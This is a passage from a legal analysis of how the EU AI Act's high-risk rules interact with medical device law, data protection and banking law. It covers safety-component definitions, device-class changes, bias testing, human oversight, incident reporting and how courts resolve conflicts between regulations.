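The second of the three questions matters a great deal for AI built into a larger product. The answer depends on the definition of a safety component, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed because Parliament and the Council feared that the old definition would make too many systems high-risk.

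A component still meets the definition if it performs a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. Under the amendment, a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An AI system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts down equipment to prevent an explosion clearly meets this test.

The AI Act has its own definition of "safety component". According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, definitions of the term in sectoral laws do not affect it, so the same part can be a safety component under one law and not under the other.

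The provider has considerable control over the first alternative because it declares the intended purpose. It has less control over the second, which depends on how the system fails. The draft guidelines count false alarms, missed detections, delays and gradual loss of performance as failures, provided the danger is more than theoretical. They count serious psychological trauma as a possible harm but exclude purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience. They do not mention unequal treatment as a danger in itself.

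Article 6(1a), also new, excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. For example, voice control in a lift that also has buttons might often get commands wrong when the speaker has a foreign accent or a speech impairment. Those people would have to press the buttons, while their neighbours would not. This is unequal but puts nobody in danger, so the voice control is not a safety component and its provider has no duty under Article 9 to examine the problem.

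Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion where failure would endanger health and safety. If passengers trapped in the lift had to call for help by voice, the voice control would be a safety component, because failing to understand them could put them in danger. In a similar example from the draft guidelines, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it qualifies as a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only adapts the heating schedule to the household's habits does not qualify, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

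The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. If the heating program failed in winter while the owners were away, the pipes might freeze and flood the house without hurting anyone. It is unclear whether the definition would make the program a safety component or Article 6(1a) would exclude it.

Article 6(1c) narrows the third question by excluding products that need third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. Suppose a wireless home camera uses AI to detect smoke and warn the residents. The AI has a safety function, but under the Radio Equipment Directive the manufacturer can assess the camera's physical safety itself. If the camera needs a notified body only for its use of radio frequencies, its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

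Few people would object to that result for radio frequencies, but it could also apply to privacy. The Radio Equipment Directive allows the Commission to require that certain equipment protect users' personal data and privacy. If the camera needed outside assessment only on that ground, Article 6(1c) would exclude it too, because a risk to privacy is not a risk to health and safety. A risk to a fundamental right could then be serious enough to require assessment by a notified body under sectoral law, yet not make the system high-risk under the AI Act.

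The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, before the amendment became law, were less strict on a related point. They would have excluded from the concept of a safety component only public interests that go beyond "health, safety and fundamental rights". The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so they cannot settle such differences.

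### A borderline case: driver assistance

Article 6(1a) includes "user assistance" among the functions it excludes, but driver assistance systems can still be safety components. A lane assistant is a safety component however its maker advertises it, because its failure could be dangerous. A system meant to wake a drowsy driver also qualifies, since its purpose is to prevent accidents.

A parking aid that beeps near obstacles is harder to classify if its maker sells it purely as a convenience. A missed beep still seems to create a new danger, because drivers who have come to rely on the beep may stop looking over their shoulder. One could argue that these drivers are no worse off than drivers without a parking aid, but the European Commission's draft guidelines count missed detections as failures and judge the danger in the context of the product, which for a parking aid includes how people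 drive with it.

Cars need approval from a public authority before sale, so they meet the third-party condition. However, Articles 9 to 15 do not directly bind makers of Section B products such as cars.

### The proposed change to Rule 11

A change to device law can alter a program's status under the AI Act, even if the Act itself is not amended. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023, December 2025) would revise the MDR. Its summary of the changes to the classification rules lists software among the devices that would move to lower risk classes, alongside reusable surgical instruments and accessories to active implants. The summary does not specify which programs would move or how far.

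A program moved from class III to IIb, or from IIb to IIa, would stay high-risk under the AI Act because a notified body would still assess it. A move from IIa to I would usually end its high-risk status.

A program that examines photographs of eczema and recommends a cream is in class IIa, so from August 2028 the maker of a new program of this kind must check whether the training images represent patients of every skin tone. If the revision moved the program to class I, it would no longer need a notified body. It would therefore not meet the third condition of Article 6(1), and Articles 9 to 15 would no longer apply. The MDR would still require adequate performance, but the maker alone would judge this before sale, and no one would have to check whether the program works equally well on dark skin.

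Under the proposal, hospitals could also transfer in-house devices to other health institutions where public health or patient safety justifies it, so a program outside the high-risk category might reach many more patients. For devices that stay in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would examine less technical documentation, sometimes reviewing only one representative device's documentation for a manufacturer's entire portfolio. Those devices would still be high-risk, but it is uncertain how closely anyone outside the company would examine each AI system.

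The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It considered one unnecessary and inappropriate because the measures were targeted simplifications that left the MDR's objectives unchanged. It estimated that they would save more than €3 billion a year. The proposal's short passage on fundamental rights covers several areas, including physical and mental integrity, data protection, access to care and the freedom to conduct a business. It does not mention non-discrimination or how a lower device class would affect a system's status under the AI Act.

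The same proposal would move the device laws to Section B, so AI duties would apply to manufacturers only through device law. The device class would still matter, because Article 6(1) would still determine which devices are high-risk.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the devices affected. Taylor Wessing writes that the "vast majority" of AI-enabled medical devices need a notified body and that only a narrow group, such as certain class I devices, may fall outside that requirement, but it gives no figure. The Commission's explanatory memorandum cites an estimate of two million kinds of medical device worldwide but doesn't state how many contain AI or how many programs would change class. If Taylor Wessing is right, that narrow group is small today, so a broad move of software from class IIa to class I could enlarge it considerably.

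### Is it sensible to rely on sectoral risk classes?

This arrangement makes practical sense. Sectoral legislators have already sorted products by physical danger, and a second, separate sorting would leave manufacturers with two sets of categories to reconcile. The third-party condition also limits the high-risk regime largely to products for which an outside assessor already exists. Without such conditions, many harmless products might need full documentation. The European Commission expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to stay outside the high-risk regime because a failure would cause only inconvenience.

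Defenders can add that Article 6(1) does not need to cover discrimination, because Annex III deals with rights separately by listing sensitive uses. This argument is strong in employment or education, where the list is fairly detailed, but weaker in healthcare, where the list leaves out most ordinary contact between patients and software.

The argument against relying on device classes is that they measure the wrong thing for this purpose. The infusion pump and the speech app show the mismatch, since only the pump's maker has to look for bias. Relying on classes also gives manufacturers a stronger reason to write a modest intended purpose, because staying in class I already spares them assessment by a notified body and now spares them most of the AI Act as well.

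The resulting safety gap is limited. If bias in a class I app harms patients' health, the MDR still covers that harm. Data protection law, equality law, and the AI Act's prohibitions and transparency duties also still apply. But there is no obligation to look for violations of rights before sale. The July 2026 amendment gives providers of AI systems that are not high-risk a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the new Article 4a states expressly that this creates no obligation to do so. The maker of the speech app can therefore choose whether to test if it serves all its users equally well.

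## Do the two sets of duties contradict each other?

The two sets of duties rarely contradict each other, if at all. The maker of an AI medical device can satisfy the AI Act and the MDR at the same time on each of the six duties compared below. The sharpest tension is with data protection law, which applies alongside both.

| Duty | How the laws relate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias with sensitive data | Would contradict data protection law without an express exception | Whether a notified body may see the data |
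| Changes to a learning system | Difference in strictness | Whether device law accepts changes approved in advance |
| Human oversight | Difference in strictness, close to contradiction in surgery | When a design may block human intervention |
| Logging | Difference in strictness from data protection law | How much a log should contain about the patient |
| Incident reporting | Mostly separate duties, with a small gap | When unequal results become a reportable breach |
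| Conformity assessment | Duplication, largely removed | Which notified bodies may act in 2028 |

The main official comparison of the two laws is MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, endorsed it. None of its 36 answers describes a case where complying with one law would mean breaking the other. However, the two groups wrote it to help manufacturers comply rather than to look for contradictions. It also does not bind courts or authorities.

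### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, which they often cannot do without such data. The maker of the skin-cancer app, for example, has to know which photographs show darker skin. Without an exception, complying with the AI Act could mean breaching the GDPR.

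Parliament and the Council included an exception in the original Act and moved it to the new Article 4a in July 2026. The exception relies on a GDPR clause that permits processing for a substantial public interest on the basis of EU law. The EU declares in the amendment's recitals that detecting and correcting bias is such an interest. It adds that providers should be able to use Article 4a while they prepare for the high-risk duties to begin.

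The GDPR otherwise continues to apply, and Article 4a adds six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date measures such as pseudonymisation.
- The provider controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
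- The provider records why it strictly needed the data.

Device law is consistent with the AI Act here. Under the joint guidance, a manufacturer's data should represent the characteristics of the patient population, including race, ethnicity, age and sex.

The condition on access is harder to apply. Article 43(3) of the AI Act applies a rule from Annex VII that gives a notified body access to training and testing data where it needs them for its work. If those data include ethnic origin, the notified body is arguably one of the "other parties" that Article 4a excludes. A sensible reading would allow this access because the AI Act provides for it, but the text does not say so. This tension is within the AI Act and does not involve the MDR.

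The condition on deletion mainly creates extra work. Both laws require the maker to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years, but the maker can keep the test results and delete the personal data behind them. If it retrains the app two years later, it may have to collect similar data again.

### Changes to a learning system

When a program changes after sale, the maker has to decide whether it needs a new assessment. The AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

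The MDR's "significant change" sounds similar but comes from its transitional rules for devices certified under the older directives. The guidance on that term, MDCG (2020), expressly excludes how notified bodies assess changes to an approved design. If a notified body has certified a device's documentation under the MDR, the closer equivalent is section 4.10 of Annex IX, which requires that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use.

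The two tests can give different answers, as these invented examples show.

| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? | Approval under the MDR? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the skin-cancer app without a prior plan, and its detection rates shift | Probably | Probably |
| The maker removes half of the app's log entries to save storage | Probably | Probably not |
| The maker fits the infusion pump with a different battery | Probably not | Probably |

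A maker can comply with both sets of duties by applying both tests to every change, so the duties differ in strictness but do not contradict each other. Applying both tests is still inconvenient, especially for software that changes every few weeks.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications, and so do not require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the initial assessment. The MDR contains no such exception, but the joint guidance interprets section 4.10 to mean that these changes should not count as changes to the certified device either. This is reasonable, since the notified body has already examined the plan. But the guidance has no legal force, and a cautious notified body could still insist on approving each change.

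The guidance requires the plan to specify the changes, describe the performance expected at the outset and explain how the maker will validate later versions. It does not require a minimum result for each group of patients. If the plan for the skin-cancer app required only an average detection rate of 90%, the app could get worse at detecting cancer in darker-skinned users without a new outside assessment.

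### Human oversight that makes results worse

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override or stop a high-risk system. According to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, the system must also halt in a safe state, and overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements assume that human involvement makes the result better, or at least safer.

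A trial with doctors gives some evidence that a doctor and a program together can do worse than the program alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4, a language model, as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial was small, used written cases in place of patients, and tested a model that is now long out of date. It also did not establish that the doctors rejected correct advice, since some may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions.

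People can also fail to correct a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations of the biased model's advice did not significantly reduce this drop. If this holds in hospitals, telling overseers about automation bias will not be enough to protect patients.

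Neither experiment shows a legal contradiction. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system but does not require them to do so often, and its list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The MDR requires the manufacturer to reduce the risks of user error. A manufacturer could satisfy both laws by keeping the override but asking the doctor to give a reason or seek a second opinion before using it. The manufacturer should also test the doctor and the program together, because the program's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the diagnoses patients will receive.

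Surgery comes closest to a real contradiction. The joint guidance says that the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk. Yet Article 14 lists a stop button among the means of oversight. The phrase "safe state" in Article 14 probably reconciles the two. A robot closing a blood vessel could accept the surgeon's stop command but finish the closure first. If the robot could not reach a safe state, the manufacturer would have to argue that an immediate stop was not appropriate. The guidance leaves that judgment to the manufacturer's risk assessment and sets no test for it.

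Home use can leave a gap in oversight. The guidance notes that a "user" under the MDR can be a layperson, while a "deployer" under the AI Act cannot be someone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. If a person uses the skin-cancer app at home, there may be no deployer, and then nobody has the deployer's duties to assign a competent overseer and monitor the system. The provider must still make oversight possible, but the overseer is the person checking their own mole. The MDR's rules on devices for laypeople cover part of this gap.

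### Logging and data minimisation

Device law and the AI Act both require traceability, but of different things. According to the joint guidance, the MDR requires the device to be traceable through the supply chain, for example by a unique identification number, while Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system's functioning to be traceable. A maker needs both records.

Logging conflicts more with the GDPR, under which organisations may collect only the personal data they need and keep them no longer than necessary. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. This exception avoids an outright contradiction. Article 12 also leaves most of the logs' content open. It requires systems to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, and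 prescribes specific entries only for certain biometric systems.

For a program used in a hospital, the maker can often keep the log short. The log could record the time, the software version, the result and a coded reference to the patient's file, while the scan stays in the hospital's archive. An app used at home may have no such archive. If the app misses a melanoma and the maker has not kept the photograph, it may be impossible to find out why.

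Bias monitoring makes the choice harder. Under the joint guidance, logging should help manufacturers detect biases they did not find before sale. The maker needs to log skin tone to detect whether the app rejects too many photographs of darker skin, but the log may then contain sensitive data, which would require the maker to meet the conditions of Article 4a. As a compromise, the maker could collect skin tone from a limited sample of users for a limited time. The guidance requires compliance with the GDPR in general terms but does not specify how much a log should contain. Makers can probably comply with both laws, but they cannot be certain that a data protection authority and an AI authority would accept the same log.

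### Reporting incidents

The AI Act and the MDR both require reports on serious incidents, so this duty could easily have been duplicated. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists the four outcomes that make an incident serious under the AI Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For medical devices, however, paragraph 10 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* limits AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights obligations, and harm to health is reported only under the MDR.

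Both laws require a report as soon as the maker has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table shows the final deadlines, counted from when the maker becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | MDR, Article 87 | AI Act, most high-risk systems | AI Act, medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | No report |
| Unanticipated serious deterioration of health | 10 days | 15 days | No report |
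| Other serious incident affecting health | 15 days | 15 days | No report |
| Serious public health threat | 2 days | No separate deadline | No report |
| Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | No report | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

A single event can still lead to two reports. If the skin-cancer app misses a melanoma in a darker-skinned user and the user dies, the maker has ten days to report the death under the MDR. If the maker also finds that the app unlawfully discriminates, it has to report that under the AI Act, possibly to a different authority. The reports only partly duplicate each other because they concern different harms.

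The reporting deadline is harder to apply to discrimination than to a death, because one missed melanoma does not reveal discrimination. The maker may only notice it months later, when it compares results across many users, and must then judge whether the difference breaches a legal obligation. Because a report would amount to an admission, the maker has a reason to interpret the evidence cautiously. The MDR is stricter than the AI Act about near misses, because its definition includes incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, while the AI Act covers only incidents that did lead to one of its listed outcomes.

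Limiting what must be reported under the AI Act creates a small gap. If the cooling system of an AI-controlled scanner leaks at night and ruins the equipment in a locked room, the damage may count as serious harm to property. But if the leak could not have harmed anyone's health, the MDR does not require a report, and neither does the AI Act, because of Article 73(10). Other law might still require one, for instance if a cyberattack caused the leak.

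Duplication also remains for other products. Article 73(9) contains a similar limit for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and Article 73(10) covers only medical devices. Neither covers lifts. If an AI door control caused a passenger's death, its provider would have to report it under the AI Act as well as make any report that lift law required.

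Guidance on this was slow to arrive. In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance and asked the public for examples of how the rules interact with other reporting regimes (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that under the draft, a deployer who identifies a serious incident has to inform the provider within 24 hours. When the Commission later proposed amending the AI Act, it still listed the reporting guidance as in preparation. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it should have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply.

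### One assessment, but by which body?

As the lung-scan example showed, Article 43(3) combines the checks under both laws in a single conformity assessment. However, for most devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies examine the technical documentation of only a representative sample, and the joint guidance confirms that this sampling continues for AI devices. A program that is high-risk under the AI Act can therefore receive a valid certificate without any outsider having examined its bias tests. The notified body does audit the manufacturer's quality management system, which should make serious omissions less likely.

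Designating notified bodies also led to duplication. Article 28(8) now allows a body to submit a single application and undergo one assessment for designation under both the AI Act and a sectoral law, but only where the sectoral law provides for such a procedure. A body designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. Experience with infusion pumps does not qualify a body to assess a neural network, so the European Union has also introduced codes for the kinds of product and AI technology that each body is competent to assess.

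The dates in the transitional rules are mismatched. Under a recital, bodies designated only under sectoral law may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until January 2028, but the high-risk duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. Article 43(3) makes January 2028 the deadline for these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act, and sets no end date for their power to assess. Because an article prevails over a recital, a body with a pending application can probably continue. If authorities took the recital literally, such a body would lose its power about six months before device makers had to use one.

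### What the joint guidance leaves open

The joint guidance is clearest about paperwork. Manufacturers may combine their technical documentation, risk management and quality management under the two laws. They may also combine the plan for monitoring a device after sale, if doing so achieves an equivalent level of protection.

It is much less specific about what the AI Act itself requires of a medical device. It postpones the details of data governance and substantial modifications until the Commission has issued general guidelines on them, and leaves devices that hospitals build for themselves to later guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) do not fill these gaps, because they deal only with whether a system is high-risk. The European Union's July 2026 amendment set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on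 integrating the AI Act's duties into existing procedures, a year before the duties apply to devices.

In 2026, Parliament and the Council reversed the joint guidance's answer on devices already on the market. The guidance had counted each unit separately, so a unit sold after the start date would have had to meet the new requirements even if the maker had sold identical ones earlier. The 2026 rule exempts the whole model. A company that had redesigned an old product because of the guidance might have done so unnecessarily.

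### The comparison in banking

Banking is a useful second test because its law seeks to prevent such different harms. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common rules for banking supervision, compared the AI Act's requirements with those of banking and payments law. It focused on assessing people's creditworthiness, the high-risk use of AI most relevant to lenders. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions and published its results in a factsheet on 21 November 2025.

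The finding is plausible partly because the drafters of the AI Act planned for the overlap. Under Article 17(4), banks can meet most of the Act's quality management duties by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and under Article 19(2) they keep AI logs as part of the records they must already keep under that law. Incident reporting works much as it does for medical devices. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, banks report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act and add an AI Act report only where fundamental rights are involved, such as when loan approvals were discriminatory.

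The two sets of duties do not contradict each other on sensitive data, though complying with both takes effort. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to use data such as ethnic origin when they assess whether a consumer can repay a loan, but a bank may need the same data to test whether its credit model disadvantages an ethnic group. The bank can comply with both laws by keeping the testing separate from the credit assessments. The data must not influence any applicant's result, and only the people who test the model may have access to them.

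The EBA compared texts, which can reveal duties that are incompatible on paper but not whether two supervisors would demand incompatible changes to the same credit model. Its finding of no "significant" contradictions also allows for minor ones, and a mapping of duties is not designed to find harms that neither law covers. The EBA saw no immediate need for new guidelines and planned further work in 2026 and 2027, including on cooperation between banking supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. It has not so far reported a contradiction that the mapping missed.

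### Are companies complaining about contradictions?

Businesses seem to complain mostly about duplication and uncertainty rather than contradictory duties. Taylor Wessing describes duplicate reporting as one of their biggest concerns. In explaining the July 2026 amendment, the European Union mentions late standards, a heavier compliance burden than expected, overlaps and the danger that authorities will interpret the rules inconsistently. It does not give an example of a duty under the AI Act that a manufacturer could fulfil only by breaking product law. There is no systematic count of complaints by type, so the shares that concern duplication and uncertainty are unknown.

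The official comparisons therefore list no true contradictions between the AI Act and the MDR. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. No notified body has had to certify a surgical robot under both laws, and no court has had to decide whether a log contained too much data. If contradictions exist, they will probably appear in cases like these, where both laws use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "necessary" and two authorities apply them differently.

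The legislator has to drop part of one duty only when the two duties contradict each other. Companies that describe every overlap as a conflict make this seem necessary more often than the evidence supports.

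## Which law gives way in a conflict?

Usually neither law gives way, because the maker of an AI medical device can comply with both the AI Act and the MDR. If the two laws did contradict each other, perhaps over the stop button of a surgical robot, a court would first look in them for a clause giving one priority over the other. If there were no such clause, the court would have to rely on general principles, which don't clearly determine which of these two laws prevails.

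### The higher, the later and the more specific law

Lawyers have three old rules for resolving conflicts between laws. The higher law prevails over the lower (lex superior), the later over the earlier (lex posterior), and the more specific over the more general (lex specialis). *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains how these rules work and where they fail. It covers international law, not EU regulations, but most legal systems have these rules, and the Commission faced a similar problem. Trade law, environmental law and human rights law had developed separately, with different aims and institutions, and sometimes applied to the same events.

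Lex superior, the principle that higher-ranking law prevails, cannot resolve a conflict between the MDR and the AI Act because both are regulations of the European Parliament and the Council, with equal rank. In the United States, by contrast, federal law can pre-empt state law. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above both regulations. The International Law Commission concluded that courts should, as far as possible, interpret a lower rule consistently with a higher one, and set the lower rule aside only if that fails. The Charter therefore mainly affects how courts interpret the two regulations.

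Lex posterior favours the AI Act, which dates from 2024, over the MDR of 2017. However, the Commission considered this rule strongest between treaties with institutional links or similar objectives, and saw no necessary presumption in favour of the later text between different fields of law. The MDR and the AI Act fall between these cases, since they share many mechanisms but protect partly different interests. Dates would also be an arbitrary guide. If Parliament and the Council adopt the revision of the MDR proposed in December 2025, the MDR will contain the later text on every point it changes, and priority could switch to it without anyone having decided that it should.

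Lex specialis is better justified because a specific rule usually takes more account of the situation and often reflects more closely what the lawmakers wanted. But the International Law Commission said that the general law stays valid, guides the interpretation of the specific law and applies wherever the specific law is silent. It added that the specific law might not prevail if it would frustrate the purpose of the general law, harm third parties who benefit from that law, or upset its balance of rights and duties.

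The Commission did not rank lex specialis (the more specific law prevails) against lex posterior (the later law prevails), and left the choice to context. This makes conflicts over AI medical devices harder to resolve, because the AI Act is the later law but the MDR is arguably the more specific one.

### When do two rules concern the same matter?

Lex specialis presupposes that both rules deal with the same matter. In *Fragmentation of international law*, the study behind the Commission's conclusions, Koskenniemi (2006) argues that the names of legal fields cannot settle whether they do. A treaty on shipping chemicals concerns the law of the sea, trade, transport and the environment. An insurer would call it a transport treaty and an environmental organisation would call it an environmental one, so if the label decided whether two treaties could conflict, the result would depend on who was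 describing them.

He prefers a practical test, under which two rules concern the same matter if someone tries to apply both to the same facts and they lead to different results. A court would ask what each law requires of the skin-cancer app's maker and whether those requirements are compatible, regardless of whether the app raises "a device question" or "an AI question".

How often laws conflict depends on how strictly "conflict" is defined. In the strict sense, two rules conflict only if a person can obey one only by breaking the other. Koskenniemi uses a wider sense, in which two rules conflict if they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. The MDR and the AI Act arguably conflict in the wider sense over whether a device's benefits can justify its risks, but they do not conflict in the strict sense, because a manufacturer can satisfy both by meeting the stricter standard.

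Two laws can both apply even when they really differ. In a dispute over southern bluefin tuna, Japan argued that a 1993 fishing convention, as the more specific and more recent treaty, excluded the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The arbitrators decided in 2000 that both treaties applied. They thought that several treaties often bear on one dispute, and saw no reason why a single act could not breach more than one.

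### Is the MDR the more specific law?

A judge who had to choose between the two laws might reasonably apply the MDR as lex specialis, because it was written for medicine. The AI Act covers recruitment software, lifts and toys, while the MDR covers only medical devices and a few similar products. The MDR also has detailed rules on clinical evidence, and its test for acceptable risk takes into account that patients often accept some danger in return for treatment.

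However, the AI Act can equally be seen as the more specific law. The MDR covers scalpels, bandages and pacemakers, most of which contain no AI. It has no rules written for training data or for systems that continue to learn after sale, which the AI Act addresses more specifically. The MDR is specific to medical devices and the AI Act is specific to AI, so the two laws overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

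A more serious difficulty is that the two laws protect different interests. One version of the skin-cancer app detects cancer equally well in everyone but rejects many photographs of dark skin. Lex specialis gives priority to the more specific rule, but the MDR has no rule on this kind of discrimination. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, the AI Act, as the general law, would fill the gap. The limits on lex specialis lead to the same result, since giving the MDR priority would harm the people whom the AI Act's rules on bias benefit.

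EU legislators can provide that the more specific rule applies, as they did for laboratory devices that are also machines. They wrote no such general clause for the AI Act and the MDR. The lex specialis argument is therefore strongest where both laws regulate the same danger to patients' health, and very weak where only the AI Act addresses the harm.

### How the Court of Justice defines a conflict

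The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has adopted a strict definition of conflict in consumer law. The leading case, *Wind Tre* (2018), concerned SIM cards that the telephone companies Wind and Vodafone sold in Italy with voicemail and internet services already switched on. According to Italy's competition authority, customers did not learn in advance that the services existed or what they cost. The authority fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000 under general consumer law.

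A court in Rome annulled the fines because it considered telecommunications law more specific. Its ruling would have left the matter to the telecommunications regulator. Under the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, more specific EU rules on such practices prevail if they conflict with the directive. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what "conflict" means in that provision.

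The CJEU answered that a conflict exists only if the other rules impose duties that are incompatible with the directive and leave companies "no margin for discretion", so a mere difference is not enough. The judges found no conflict, since the telecommunications rules did not regulate this kind of selling. Those rules also applied "without prejudice" to EU consumer protection law, which the judges took to mean that the general directive continued to apply.

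A later case is closer to the position of a device maker, because both laws did regulate the conduct. In *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato*, which the CJEU decided on 30 April 2026, the supermarket chain had sold pasta in packaging that emphasised its Italian origin, although much of the wheat came from elsewhere. The competition authority fined Lidl €1 million under general consumer law. Lidl argued that only food labelling law applied, under which the Italian fine would have been between €3,000 and €24,000.

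The judges agreed that food law contained specific rules on misleading information, but they found no conflict because a company can comply with both laws. They described the rules as complementary because the general directive centres on consumers' economic interests, while the food rule protects consumers' interests, economic or not, for reasons of health and food safety. The same misleading packet could therefore breach both. By this reasoning, a difference in protected interests is a reason to apply both laws rather than choose between them.

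Neither judgment concerns AI, and both interpret a clause in one directive. But if a court used the same definition for the AI Act and the MDR, it would seldom find a conflict. For example, the flexible wording of Article 14 of the AI Act leaves the surgical robot's manufacturer some discretion over the stop button.

The strict definition has a drawback, because complying with both laws in practice means complying with the stricter one. Suppose Ebers is right that the MDR allows an opaque but more accurate diagnostic program that the AI Act does not. The MDR does not oblige anyone to sell the program, so its maker can obey both laws by keeping it off the market. No conflict exists in the Court's sense, yet patients lose the better diagnosis, and the assessment of medical benefit under the MDR has no effect.

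The CJEU softened this result for food. It held that the general directive cannot, in principle, prohibit a practice that meets all the requirements of the food rule. This gives only weak support to a device maker who argues that a device that satisfies the MDR should be safe from objections under the AI Act. The judges were comparing two rules with broadly similar duties, under a directive that gives sectoral law priority in a conflict, whereas the AI Act requires full compliance with both laws. The argument might help a maker on a pure question of patient safety, but probably not much on discrimination.

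### The AI Act's own clauses

Because the general rules are uncertain, the AI Act's own conflict clauses matter more. The International Law Commission advised states to write such clauses for treaties that might conflict, to make them clear and specific to particular provisions, and to link them to a way of settling disputes. The AI Act has several conflict clauses that work in quite different ways.

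| Clause | Where it applies | Which law gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(2) | High-risk AI in Section B products, such as cars | Most of the AI Act |
| Article 2(7) | Personal data | The AI Act, apart from two provisions |
| Article 2(9) | Consumer protection and product safety law | Neither |
| Article 8(2) | AI in Section A products, such as medical devices | Neither, but the maker can merge paperwork |
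| Article 9(10) | Risk management | Neither, but the maker can run one process |
| Article 17(3) | Quality management | Neither, but the maker can run one system |
| Article 2(13) | High-risk AI that qualifies by the product route | Parts of the AI Act, once the Commission has acted |

Article 2(2) prevents conflicts by exempting Section B products from most of the AI Act. Even the Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision, apply to these products only to the extent that EU institutions have written the high-risk requirements into the sector's own law.

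Article 2(7) of the AI Act gives priority to data protection law. In the version the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Act does not affect the GDPR, without prejudice to Article 4a, the exception for bias testing, and Article 59, which allows the re-use of personal data in sandboxes for certain systems in the public interest. If a logging duty really contradicted the GDPR, the logging duty would have to give way.

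Product safety law has no such priority. Under Article 2(9), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), the AI Act applies "without prejudice" to other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety. In *Wind Tre*, the CJEU took the same phrase to mean that the other law continues to apply. On that reading, Article 2(9) preserves the MDR but does not make it prevail over the AI Act.

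Article 8(2) of the AI Act makes the provider of a product under Section A of Annex I responsible for full compliance with all applicable requirements. To avoid duplication, the provider may build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into its existing procedures under product law. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) offer the same option for risk management and quality management.

The three integration clauses therefore change where the maker does the work, but not what it must achieve. The maker of the skin-cancer app may keep a single risk file, but that file must cover discrimination as well as missed cancers.

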